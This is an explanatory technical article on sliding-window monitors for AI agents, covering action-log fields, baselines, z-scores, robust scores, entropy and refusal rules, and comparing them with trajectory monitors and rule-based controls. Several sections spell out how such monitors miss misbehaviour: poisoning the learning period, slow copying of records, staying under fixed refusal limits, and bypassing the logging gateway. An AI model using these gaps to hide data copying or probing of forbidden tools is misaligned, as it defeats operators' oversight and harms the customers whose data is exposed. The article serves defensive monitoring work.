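# Monitoring AI agents over sliding time windows: what tracking each agent's behaviour can and cannot detect

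## What a sliding-window monitor is

A sliding-window monitor is a program that keeps a running record of one AI agent's recent actions, such as those from the last minute or the last fifty, and raises an alarm when that record departs from the agent's normal pattern. Security researchers began developing the method for computer accounts in the 1980s and for running programs in the 1990s, and some of what they learned carries over to AI agents.

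### Agents and their logs

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a workable one: an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages. In practice, a language model receives a task and a list of tools. To use a tool, it writes a request (a tool call) containing the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or stops to ask a question.

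Each turn of that cycle can add an entry to the action log, the time-stamped record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. An example from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, shows a call with its own identifier, the tool name "get_weather", the argument "Paris" and the result "rainy, 57°F". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it was serving, and the type of error if something failed. The monitoring platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) also records the tools an agent planned to use, the actions that a policy denied, and the outcome of the session.

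The example here and in every later calculation is an invented customer-support agent. It is allowed to use three tools, which look up an order, search the help articles and send a reply to the customer. It makes six tool calls a minute on average, including failed calls. It isn't allowed to issue refunds, so a request for the refund tool is refused. Ten entries from its log might look like this, with a window of five actions moving down the list.

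| No. | Time | Tool requested | Result | Actions in window | Refusals in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:03 | Order lookup | Found | – | – |
| 2 | 10:00:11 | Help search | Found | – | – |
| 3 | 10:00:24 | Reply | Sent | – | – |
| 4 | 10:00:31 | Order lookup | Found | – | – |
| 5 | 10:00:45 | Help search | Found | 1–5 | 0 |
| 6 | 10:00:52 | Refund | Refused | 2–6 | 1 |
| 7 | 10:00:58 | Order lookup | Found | 3–7 | 1 |
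| 8 | 10:01:04 | Refund | Refused | 4–8 | 2 |
| 9 | 10:01:09 | Refund | Refused | 5–9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10:01:21 | Reply | Sent | 6–10 | 3 |

The window fills at action 5. When action 6 arrives, action 1 drops out, and each later action replaces the oldest one in the window. This is a count window, because it holds a fixed number of actions. A clock-time window covers a fixed duration, such as the last 60 seconds, and holds however many actions fall inside it.

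### From the log to an alarm

The monitor first collects the latest actions and computes a feature, a number that describes the window. In the table, the feature is the count of refused requests. The monitor then compares the feature with the baseline, the range of values the operator treats as normal for this agent. Suppose windows from past weeks almost never held more than one refusal, and the operator has set the threshold, the value at which the monitor raises an alarm, at three. The alarm goes off at action 9. The refund requests began at action 6, so the detection delay is three actions, or 17 seconds.

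*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), recommends reducing the agent's freedom after an alarm by pausing the tools that change things, switching to a dry run in which calls have no effect, or requiring a person's approval. That seems sensible because the alarm reveals little about why the agent acted as it did. An attacker may have used a message to get the support agent to pay out money, or the company may have owed the customer a refund and the agent kept trying the obvious tool. Many operators would call the second case a false alarm, meaning an alarm raised on acceptable behaviour.

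Two properties of the method are already visible in these ten lines. One is that the window forgets. If every later action is a permitted one, the count falls to two at action 11 and to zero at action 14, and from then on only the stored log holds any trace of the episode. The other is that everything depends on the feature. Had the operator counted all tool calls over the last 60 seconds, the monitor would have found eight of them at 10:01:09, against an average of six. The usual measure of such a gap is the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the baseline mean:

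z = (8 − 6) / 2.45 ≈ 0.8

A value less than one standard deviation above the mean is not unusual, so a monitor that counted only calls would not have flagged any of the episode.

Published designs therefore compute several features at once. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an optional monitor with a window of 20 events. It measures features including how often each tool appears, how much each tool's arguments vary and how the calls are spaced in time, then combines them into a single distance from the baseline. The aim was to test whether this distance could reveal a hijacked account or a gradual drift in behaviour.

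### The assumption behind the example's numbers

The standard deviation of 2.45 rests on an assumption. Treat the support agent's calls as independent of one another and equally likely at any moment. A stream of events like that is a Poisson process, and the probability of exactly k calls in a window of T minutes is

P(k) = e^(−6T) · (6T)^k / k!

This distribution has a mean of 6T and a standard deviation of √(6T), which are 6 and about 2.45 for a one-minute window. The agent makes exactly six calls in 16% of minutes, no calls in about 0.25%, and twelve or more in 2%.

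Real agents work in bursts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 35,037 sessions from one day of production use of a coding agent. The median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime and spent the rest waiting, for example for a person's approval or further instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. Once an agent is working, its requests to the model follow one another almost immediately. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between these requests is near zero, compared with two to five seconds in workloads that people drive. Tool calls also vary widely in length. For the Claude coding agent in *TraceLab* (2026), 70% of tool calls finished in under a second, while the 4.9% that ran for more than a minute took up 92% of total tool time.

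Suppose the support agent kept its average of six calls a minute but worked only one minute in five. It would make about thirty calls in each working minute and none in the others, and the standard deviation of the count would rise from 2.45 to about 12. An alarm set at twelve calls, which the Poisson agent reaches in 2% of minutes, would go off in almost every working minute. The support agent's figures therefore only illustrate how rate, window and threshold depend on each other, and anyone building a monitor has to replace them with measured values.

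### Rules, windows and whole tasks

A sliding window is one of three common ways to check an agent, and the three differ mainly in what information they receive.

A single-action rule checks one action against a written policy, then allows or blocks it. Microsoft (2026) released an open-source set of such controls, the Agent Governance Toolkit. According to the overview in *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the software intercepts every tool call before it runs and checks it against the policy, and a single rule typically takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. Microsoft gives the example of a database command to delete every user whose account was created before the present moment, which means all users. A rule can stop that call without any information about the agent's past, whereas a monitor that reads the log can detect it only after the damage is done. Microsoft also describes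 an agent that makes 10,000 calls in a minute. Each call may be within policy, so the control has to count them. A rate limit does this, and is in effect a crude sliding window with a fixed ceiling instead of a learned baseline. The toolkit also includes a rogue-agent detector that works from windows of actions.

A sliding-window monitor receives the most recent part of the log, usually summarized as a few numbers. Most simple versions don't receive the customer's request, so they can compare the agent's actions only with its own past behaviour.

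A trajectory monitor reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task, called the trajectory, and judges what it is leading to. The monitor is usually a language model itself. Anthropic's study of agents used two sources of data that show how much difference the wider view makes. For customers who build their own agents, the company analysed tool calls one at a time and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish.

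Some designs fall in between. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* uses a "guardian" model to review calls that an earlier check has flagged. The guardian receives the user's objective, the call, the history and the agent's plan, but not the text of documents. It is instructed to distrust the call's arguments, since the agent may have copied an attacker's words into them. *BekchiAI* uses less computation. It compares the set of tools in the agent's plan with the set the agent used over the session, and lists the unplanned and missing tools.

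Suppose a customer asks the support agent where her parcel is, and the agent looks up a different customer's order and includes his home address in its reply. A rule that checks only the tool's name allows both calls because they use permitted tools. The window monitor raises no alarm either, because the number of calls and the mix of tools are ordinary. A trajectory monitor reads the question, the lookup and the reply, so it could notice the mismatch, though a language model can also misjudge what it reads. In other cases, the window monitor can have the advantage. If the agent has one refused request in each of thirty consecutive conversations, a monitor that reads one task at a time sees a single refusal each time, which is easy to dismiss, while a window that spans the conversations contains all thirty.

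### Where the method comes from

The idea that logs could expose misuse dates to at least 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed it in a technical report for a classified customer, according to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter. Dorothy Denning generalized it in "An Intrusion-Detection Model", which she presented in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987. Her model has the basic structure of an agent monitor. It keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, matches each new log record with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies.

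Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built their method around the window in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They studied programs rather than people, and recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, read it and so on. They slid a short window over a trace of normal behaviour and noted which calls followed which, and at what distance. Then they slid the same window over a new trace and counted the pairs that had not occurred at that distance in the normal trace. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

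For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six, the database of normal patterns had only about 1,500 entries. When Forrest and colleagues compared other common programs with that database, roughly 5 to 32% of the sequences were abnormal. The method ignored each call's arguments and timing, and the researchers acknowledged that some intrusions might be detectable only from the information it ignored.

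Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, added automatic response by extending Linux to slow a program down when its sequences of system calls became unusual. Commercial products later applied the same reasoning to employees' accounts under the name "user behaviour analytics". From 2015, the term "user and entity behaviour analytics" also covered devices, servers and applications.

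AI agents don't fit this tradition well. The field security chief of Exabeam, a vendor with an interest in the subject, describes the differences in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. An employee who is active at three in the morning may be suspicious, but an agent may legitimately work at any hour, so one of the most familiar signs of a stolen account is much less useful. An agent can also access dozens of services within seconds for a single task. High volume is therefore normal, and if a security team takes ten minutes to open an alert, the agent may have finished long before.

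The harder difference is that an agent's work changes with each task. Forrest and colleagues chose privileged system programs partly because their range of behaviour is limited and relatively stable. The code of sendmail, for example, fixes which sequences it can produce, but the support agent's next call depends on what a customer has just typed. On the morning of a product recall, its lookups and replies might look nothing like the previous week's, even though nothing is wrong.

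## Recording the actions and learning what is normal

The support agent's ten-line log recorded a time, a tool and a result for each action. From these an operator could count refused requests, but could not tell whether one customer prompted all three refund requests, or whether the agent asked for the same refund each time. To answer such questions, an operator has to choose the log's fields before the agent starts work, because missing details can rarely be fully reconstructed afterwards.

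### What each entry needs

A fuller entry for action 6, the first refund request, would have nine fields.

| Field | Entry for action 6 | Question that needs the field |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Support agent, version 14, copy 3 | Which baseline applies to this action? |
| Parent agent | None | Did another agent hand over this job? |
| User | Customer 4471 | Did the refusals come from one customer's conversation or from many? |
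| Assigned task | "My parcel is late" | Does a refund fit what the customer asked for? |
| Tool | Refund | Has the mix of tools changed? |
| Arguments | Order 20931, $480 | Did the agent repeat one request or try several? |
| Result | None, because the call did not run | What information did the agent obtain? |
| Refusal | Refused, tool not permitted | What did the agent attempt and fail to do? |
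| Time | 10:00:52 | In what order, and how fast, did the agent act? |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that one missing field in a log can make a whole group of questions unanswerable. They consider rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's prior approval. An auditor checking the log may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If none of the relevant entries has a field for approvals, the auditor can't tell, however many entries there are. The researchers say this is not a deep result, but it applies directly to the support agent that sent one customer's address to another. To find that error later, an auditor has to compare the customer in the conversation with the owner of the order, so the log must record the user, the arguments and the result.

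A log can easily miss refusals, because a blocked call changes nothing in the system it was meant for. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor can't distinguish routine work from an attempt to get round the policy. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns against the opposite mistake of logging only errors in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*. The log needs successful calls too, because most of the baseline comes from them.

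The user and the parent agent need separate fields because an agent acting for a user is not the user, as *SARC* (2026) notes. That framework for governing agents requires each entry to record the whole chain from the person who made the request to the agent that called the tool, including which agent planned the action and which carried it out.

Ready-made formats don't cover all nine fields. AWS's suggested basic schema records the time, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the agent's stated reason, the outcome and a code that links related entries. It has no separate field for the user, the parent agent or the arguments. In OpenTelemetry, chat history and system instructions are optional, so a log made with the default settings may not show the agent's task.

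How far anyone can trust a log also depends on which software writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps its own log can leave an action out, so the gateway that passes calls to the tools is a safer place to record them. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking actions before they ran and storing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds of delay, which is negligible for an agent that makes six calls a minute.

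A log with all nine fields also stores customers' names, addresses and complaints. AWS recommends removing personal data before storing an entry, because otherwise every later use of the log becomes a data-protection matter. But deleting the customer and the order number would hide the address error again. One compromise is to replace each with a code that stays the same for the same customer or order, so that entries can still be compared without the name. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limiting access as well, so that each role can read only the parts of the record it needs.

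### Deciding what counts as one agent

A monitor needs a rule for which actions belong in the same window. Credentials are the obvious choice because the tools already check them, but several agents may share one. Suppose five copies of the support agent do, and nothing else in the log tells them apart. Together they average thirty calls a minute, with a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. One copy then doubles its rate from six calls to twelve:

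z for the shared credential = (36 − 30) / 5.48 ≈ 1.1

z for that copy alone = (12 − 6) / 2.45 ≈ 2.4

Sharing the credential cuts the signal by more than half, and if another copy were idle in that minute, the total would not change.

Agents can also be hard to distinguish from people and ordinary software. The audit logs of Microsoft Entra, a system for managing accounts, do not separate agents by default. An agent's actions appear under an application's account or, if the agent has its own user account, under that account. Microsoft's documentation describes newer fields that give the type of agent and the blueprint, or template, it came from. Operators still have to update their alert rules to use these fields, because existing rules do not recognize the new values, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*.

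How long an agent's identity should last is an open question. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asked for comments on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as its task. A fixed identity lets the monitor build up a history of the agent's behaviour. An identity that expires with the task limits the use of a stolen credential, but the monitor then starts each task without that history.

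Sub-agents make this a practical problem. Suppose the support agent creates a sub-agent to check one order, and the sub-agent makes four calls and ends. The five-action window never fills, so the monitor never computes a feature for it. A hundred such sub-agents could make 400 calls without filling a single window. Computing a window for the job as well as for each agent solves this. The log format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes this possible with separate identifiers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that hands work from one agent to another responsible for keeping these identifiers consistent.

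The monitor can then keep a baseline for each role, such as "order checker, version 14", while using the windows to track individual agents and jobs. This lets it compare a sub-agent with its role's baseline from the first call.

#### Agents that are hard to catch running

All this assumes that the agent's actions reach the log. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well a company could find the agents its employees run without approval. Its open-source program, Agent Detector, scans a Windows computer every hour for processes that connect to an AI service and for traces such as installed tools and configuration files. Canale and Soulis tried it on twelve synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, repeating the tests five times on one workstation.

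One of the agents called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Canale and Soulis scanned it 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had a connection open at 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it at 15 of the 40, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23 to 54%). Evenly spaced scans gave more erratic results. Agent Detector caught the agent in three of five runs with ordinary user rights and in none of five with administrator rights. This difference came from timing rather than rights, because the outcome depended on whether the last scan began before the agent closed its connection, about 26 seconds into the run.

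Another agent ran for five seconds and exited before the scan, so the program missed it. An hourly scan at a random moment has about a 1 in 720 chance of falling within those five seconds. Windows kept a trace that the Python interpreter had run, but the trace doesn't show whether the interpreter was running an agent.

A gateway that records every call avoids this sampling problem, but an employee's home-made script that bypasses the gateway leaves no entries and therefore has no window. Nor can the operator reliably identify the agent from its behaviour alone. Canale and Soulis also ran "behavioural twins", copies of the agents' scripts that connected to ordinary services instead of AI ones. Two simple rules based on connections and running commands flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. Agent Detector flagged none of the harmless workloads because it also checked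 which service each one connected to.

Those results show which kinds of agent a scan misses, but not what share of agents it would detect at a real company. The agents were synthetic, most kept their connections open throughout, and the researchers had corrected two of the program's rules after earlier runs of the same tests.

### What to compare the agent with

The most common baseline is the agent's own history. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data per agent, including how often it chooses each tool and how often it passes a case to a person. Boomi, which sells software for managing agents, uses 30 days. According to its *Detecting anomalies*, the product computes the mean and standard deviation of each measure over that period, then compares each hour's highest and lowest values with them.

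AWS explains in *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* that detectors with too little history produce false alarms, which erode confidence in the whole system. Estimating a simple average doesn't take weeks of data. If the support agent's calls were a Poisson process, one hour of data would be enough to estimate their mean rate to within about 0.3 calls a minute (2.45 / √60). But working patterns change with the day of the week, and even four weeks of data include only four examples of each day.

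Rare events take longer still. Suppose the operator wants to be confident that three refusals in one minute happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal minutes. If the true probability is p and the minutes are independent, the chance of observing n minutes without a single case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

If p is 1 in 10,000, n is about 30,000 minutes, or 21 days of continuous work. That falls within AWS's range, though AWS doesn't make this calculation. An agent that works one minute in five would need about fifteen weeks.

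*TraceAegis* (2025) converts past runs into rules rather than averages. The rules describe how an agent's tools relate to each other and under what conditions the agent uses them. They become more complete as the system processes more runs, so an unfamiliar sequence early on may only be one that the agent hasn't needed before.

A peer group of agents with the same role gives a new agent a baseline on its first day. Agents made from one Microsoft Entra blueprint are a natural group because they can inherit the same basic permissions. The group has to be narrow, because a threshold shared by agents with different normal patterns produces false alarms or misses. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* notes this problem for coding agents and agents that retrieve documents. For a customer-support agent, it suggests tracking outgoing emails and retrievals across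 customers, and tracking those retrievals might have caught the address error. Even within a good group, a difference should raise an alarm only if it is suspicious in itself. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks on computers, includes this rule in its instructions for comparing a suspect with its closest match and with harmless peers. Comparing peers also can't reveal a faulty update that changes all of them at once.

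A written permission profile needs no learning period. The support agent's profile lists three tools, so the refund request stands out from the first day. But the profile doesn't specify how many order lookups are normal, and it is hard to write for an agent with varied work. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the minimum necessary permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. A profile can therefore cover the clear prohibitions from the start, while the expected quantities come first from peers and then from the agent's own history.

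### How baselines go wrong

With too little history, alarms cluster in an agent's first days and on ordinary firsts, such as its first Monday or first month-end. The mean and standard deviation also jump whenever another day's data arrives. Boomi judges new agents on whatever limited data it has, and relies on flagging only large deviations. Another remedy is to start from the peers and shift gradually to the agent's own record:

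baseline mean = (n × own mean + k × peer mean) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of days of data from the agent itself, and k is the weight the operator gives the peers, also measured in days. Suppose a new support agent averages nine calls a minute, its peers average six, and k is 10. The baseline is 7.0 calls a minute after five days and about 8.3 after thirty, when most of the weight is on the agent's own data.

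A new model or a change of instructions shifts several features at once, in every copy of the agent, and they stay at the new level. The date of the shift usually identifies the change that caused it, which is why AWS recommends showing anomalies next to deployments and configuration changes. Each version therefore needs its own baseline. Boomi keeps one for each combination of agent name, software version and the environment the agent runs in. A supplier may also update a model without changing the name that customers use, so OpenTelemetry has one field for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and another for the model that produced the response, such as the dated version "gpt-4-0613".

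However, separate baselines again leave too little history. A team that releases a new version every week will never collect two weeks of data on any version. It can use the previous version in place of the peers in the formula above, or run the old and new versions on the same requests before the release and measure the difference.

A new task can cause a similar shift without any release. During the product recall mentioned earlier, the assigned-task field would show that customers were asking different questions. The operator can keep separate baselines for the main types of request if each type is common enough to supply enough data.

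Misbehaviour during the learning period is harder to notice because it suppresses alarms instead of causing them. Suppose that in 5% of the minutes used for learning, someone was using the support agent to copy customer records at thirty calls a minute. The other minutes were normal, with a mean of six. The baseline then becomes

mean = 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 30 = 7.2

variance = 7.2 + 0.95 × (6 − 7.2)² + 0.05 × (30 − 7.2)² ≈ 34.6

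and the standard deviation is about 5.9 instead of 2.45. (The 7.2 at the start of the variance is the ordinary Poisson variation within the two kinds of minute.) If the copying later resumes at a more cautious twenty calls a minute, the z-score is 2.2. With a clean baseline it would have been 5.7. An alarm set at three standard deviations would miss the copying because the earlier copying had stretched the baseline.

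A standard deviation far above the square root of the mean can indicate misbehaviour in the learning data, but bursts of legitimate work have the same effect. Disagreement with the peer group or the permission profile is better evidence. Before accepting a baseline, an operator can check the learning data against the profile, read the most extreme windows and remove anything unexplained. Using the median and the middle half of the values instead of the mean and standard deviation also helps. In this example, the median is six calls and the middle half runs from four to eight, with or without the copying. These measures no longer protect the baseline if the misbehaviour fills most of the learning period.

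In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network, with people, devices and services rather than AI agents. During a 12-hour warm-up, one set of detection rules ran on harmless activity, and the system then muted each rule for the accounts that had triggered it. False alarms fell from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks found fell only from 69% to 60%. But the simulation had labels identifying harmless activity, which a real company lacks, so an attacker already at work during the warm-up could also be exempted.

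### Fixed or updated

A fixed baseline gets out of date. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. Suppose business grows and the support agent's average rises from six calls a minute to nine. The share of minutes with twelve or more calls rises from 2% to 20%, so an alarm set at twelve goes off ten times as often even though nothing is wrong. Someone then has to review the change and approve a new baseline, and do so again after the next change.

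AWS recommends rolling updates to the baseline, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. This saves labour, but any lasting change in the agent's behaviour gradually becomes part of the baseline. If the support agent suddenly doubles its rate to twelve calls a minute and stays there, the z-score is 2.4 on the first day. With a rolling 30-day baseline, the score falls to 0.7 after fifteen days, when half the data comes from the new behaviour, and to zero after thirty. A slow drift may never produce a high score.

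An operator can limit the damage by keeping any window that raised an alarm out of the baseline updates until someone has explained it. The operator can also save the first reviewed baseline of each version and compare the current one with it about once a month. A summary is enough for that, but it needs to be stored separately from operational logs, which AWS suggests keeping for only 30 to 90 days.

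## Turning a window of actions into an alarm

Once there is a log and a baseline, the monitor needs a statistic, a formula that turns the latest window into a single number to compare with the threshold. The formula determines which kinds of behaviour can set off the alarm.

### The number of calls

The simplest statistic is the z-score of the call rate:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the number of calls in the window, and m and s are the baseline mean and standard deviation. For the support agent, m is 6 and s is 2.45, so a threshold of 2.5 corresponds to 12.1 calls and the alarm goes off at 13. In the Poisson model, about 0.9% of ordinary minutes have 13 or more calls. An agent stuck in a loop, or one copying records as fast as its tools allow, can reach 13 calls within seconds. But the statistic can't detect that the agent has stopped working. A minute with no calls scores −6 / 2.45 = −2.45,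 so even an alarm with a lower limit of −2.5 would not go off.

The baseline should not include the window under test. An early beta of Agent Assembly's *aa-gateway* (version 0.0.1-beta.1), a program for controlling agents, includes it. The program divides an agent's recent actions into 12 equal intervals, computes the mean and standard deviation of the 12 counts, and checks the newest of the 12 for a spike. A spike therefore raises the mean and standard deviation it is compared with, which makes it harder to detect.

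Suppose that eleven intervals contain a calls each and the newest contains a + d. Then

mean = a + d / 12

standard deviation = d√11 / 12

z = (11d / 12) / (d√11 / 12) = √11 ≈ 3.32

The size of the spike, d, cancels out. Any variation among the earlier intervals lowers the score, so 3.32 is the highest possible value. The table applies this to the support agent with one hour of history in five-minute intervals. Calls per interval follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 30.

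| Calls in the newest five minutes | z with the newest interval left out | z with the newest interval included |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 49 | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 542 | 3.3 |

The threshold is set elsewhere in the program, and if it were above 3.32 standard deviations, the alarm could never go off. Computing the mean and standard deviation from only the eleven earlier intervals would remove this limit.

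A less obvious weakness of the same code is that its intervals divide the time between the oldest and newest recorded actions, rather than a fixed hour. If an agent is idle for longer than the window and then makes ten calls a second, the history contains only the burst. Each interval has about the same number of calls, so the steady burst looks normal. One of the program's own tests records 120 actions a tenth of a second apart and correctly checks for a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation near zero. The code also fails to detect an agent going silent, because the newest interval ends at the last action rather than at the present.

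Agent Assembly also counts how often an agent makes the same call with the same arguments, which is a sensible way to find loops. However, the code clears these counts only when the window is empty, and a one-hour window is practically never empty for an agent making six calls a minute. If the support agent runs one common help search ten times an hour, its count reaches 1,680 after a week, and an alarm for loops would eventually go off over routine work. Copying, by contrast, keeps the counts low. An agent that looks up a thousand different orders produces a thousand separate counts of one, because each order number is a different argument.

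### Scores based on the median

A robust score is less sensitive to extreme values like those that stretched the standard deviation in the earlier example of copied customer records. It uses the median instead of the mean, and replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

robust score = (x − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

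The factor of 1.48 puts the robust score on about the same scale as a z-score when the data follow a normal distribution. Suppose the support agent's baseline consists of nine minutes with 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 30 calls. The median is 6, and the distances from it (2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 24) have a median of 1. A new minute with 20 calls has a robust score of (20 − 6) / (1.48 × 1) ≈ 9.5. Its ordinary z-score is only 1.5, because the single minute with 30 calls raises the mean to 8.7 and the standard deviation to 7.6.

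The method fails when more than half of the baseline values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. It therefore doesn't work for refusal counts, which are zero in nearly every window. It also doesn't work for calls per minute when an agent works one minute in five, unless the operator leaves out the idle minutes or counts over longer periods.

SecureAuth's *Anomalies*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, describes detectors built on robust scores. For each agent, the product compares the number of tool calls in an hour with the same hour of the day over the previous 60 days. An alarm requires a score of 5 (3.5 for human users), at least 30 calls, and a count above the 90th percentile of the agent's history. A score of 8 raises the severity from low to medium, 20 to high and 40 to critical. Severity rises by one level if the agent is the most extreme among at least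 20 peers in the organization, and falls by one if the agent has had a higher count before. The last adjustment is useful for agents that work in bursts, since a busy hour may be far from the median without being a record.

For the support agent, the median is 360 calls an hour. If SecureAuth scales the MAD in the usual way, the alarm goes off at about 455. An attacker who used the agent to copy 40 extra records an hour would take 960 a day, and the hourly total would pass 455 in fewer than 1 hour in 200. A detector that checks each hour separately mostly misses slow copying of this sort.

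These detectors also respond only to increases, so they raise no alarm when an agent's cost, call volume or error rate falls below its baseline. That is reasonable for cost, since few operators want an alarm about a cheap day. But a fall can be the main sign of trouble, and these detectors would miss it. The support agent might stop passing difficult complaints to a person, or start answering from memory without looking up orders. An agent that had begun to work through a tool outside the log would also appear to be doing less.

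### New tools and refused requests

Some events are informative even when they happen once, such as an agent's first use of a tool. To detect this, the monitor doesn't need to estimate an average. It keeps a set of the tools the agent has used and raises an alarm when the agent requests one outside the set. This catches an agent that an attacker has redirected to unfamiliar work, as long as the work needs a tool the agent hasn't used before.

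It is hard to choose how long a tool should stay in the set after its last use. SecureAuth treats a tool as new if the user has not used it for more than 90 days. If an agent has a legitimate use for a tool at random times, once every 100 days on average, then e^(−90/100), or 41%, of those uses will come more than 90 days after the previous one and count as new. A short learning period causes more false alarms. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes a monitor that learns for 24 hours and then flags new file paths, new internet domains and unusual call rates. A domain that the agent needs once a week on average has an 87% chance of not appearing in those 24 hours, in which case the monitor will flag its first use.

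Detection also depends on whose history the monitor checks. SecureAuth applies its new-tool rule to users rather than to individual agents. If one of a user's agents regularly issues refunds, another agent's first refund request does not count as new. Aegis' *Anomaly Detection*, another monitor that builds a profile for each agent, has a separate setting that flags an agent's first action of any type and would catch this request. Neither rule can detect new uses of an old tool, such as looking up the wrong customer's address.

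Refused requests are similar, because someone has already decided that the agent shouldn't make them. The refusals in the ten-line log reached the operator's threshold of three within 17 seconds, but most published rules would not have raised an alarm. The sample alert in Scarab's *Anomaly Detection*, which documents a system that runs agents under restricted permissions, reports five refusals in 30 seconds. Rencore's *Governance guide*, which covers alerts for Microsoft's toolkit, also suggests five. SecureAuth's threshold is ten in an hour, and it rates 25 as high severity. Aegis uses a proportion, with a limit of half, so the result depends on which actions are counted. Three of the agent's last five actions were refused, or 60%, but those three were only 30% of all ten.

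The total doesn't distinguish an agent that keeps retrying one tool from an agent that is trying to find out which tools it can use. SecureAuth therefore has a second rule, which raises an alarm when an agent is refused five different tools in an hour. The support agent could request refunds all day without setting it off. That seems right, because repeated requests for one tool often mean that the agent has the wrong instructions or too few permissions. Requests for five forbidden tools are harder to explain innocently. Still, the company notes that a policy may be blocking legitimate work, and it lists the refused tools so that a reviewer can check.

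A fixed limit is easy to understand, but an agent can easily stay below it. An agent that made nine forbidden requests every hour would make 216 a day without reaching the hourly limit of ten. A rule based on refusals also can't detect misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use.

Planting a false secret can provide stronger evidence from a single event. Scarab stores fake passwords, known as canary tokens, that no legitimate task needs. If one appears in a tool's result, either the software that removes secrets has failed or a tool is leaking data. No baseline is necessary, because the tokens normally never appear. Scarab sends its alarms first to the suspect agent's parent, the agent that created it, and only unhandled alarms continue up to a person. This could be a problem if the parent is the source of the bad instructions.

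### The mix of tools, and Microsoft's detector

Shannon entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions over different types:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of actions of type i. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An agent that repeats a single action has an entropy of 0, and an agent that uses n tools equally often has an entropy of log₂ n. The first five actions in the support agent's log were two lookups, two help searches and a reply:

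H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.52 bits

The last five actions were three refund requests, a lookup and a reply, with an entropy of 1.37 bits. The difference is small even though the agent had begun repeating a forbidden request. Entropy depends only on the proportions of the actions, not their names, so if the agent replaced every help search with a refund request, the value wouldn't change. The measure is more useful at the extremes. A loop lowers it towards zero, and an agent working through a long list of unfamiliar tools raises it.

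Microsoft uses entropy in the rogue-agent detector that belongs to its governance toolkit. As Microsoft's *Tutorial 05 — Agent Reliability Engineering* describes it, the detector combines three signals into one risk level:

- a z-score for call frequency, with a 60-second window and a threshold of 2.5;
- the entropy of the agent's actions, which counts as too repetitive below 0.3 and too chaotic above 3.5;
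- the use of any tool outside the agent's list of permitted tools.

At a high risk level the detector recommends quarantining (isolating) the agent. The tutorial doesn't state the base of the logarithm, and the base changes the meaning of both entropy limits. In bits, an agent needs at least 12 different actions to exceed the upper limit of 3.5, because log₂ 11 is 3.46 and log₂ 12 is 3.58. With natural logarithms it needs at least 34. The support agent makes about six calls a minute, so in an ordinary 60-second window it could not exceed the upper limit with either base, even if every call requested a different tool. The upper limit can matter only for agents with many kinds of action, or for entropy computed over a longer history.

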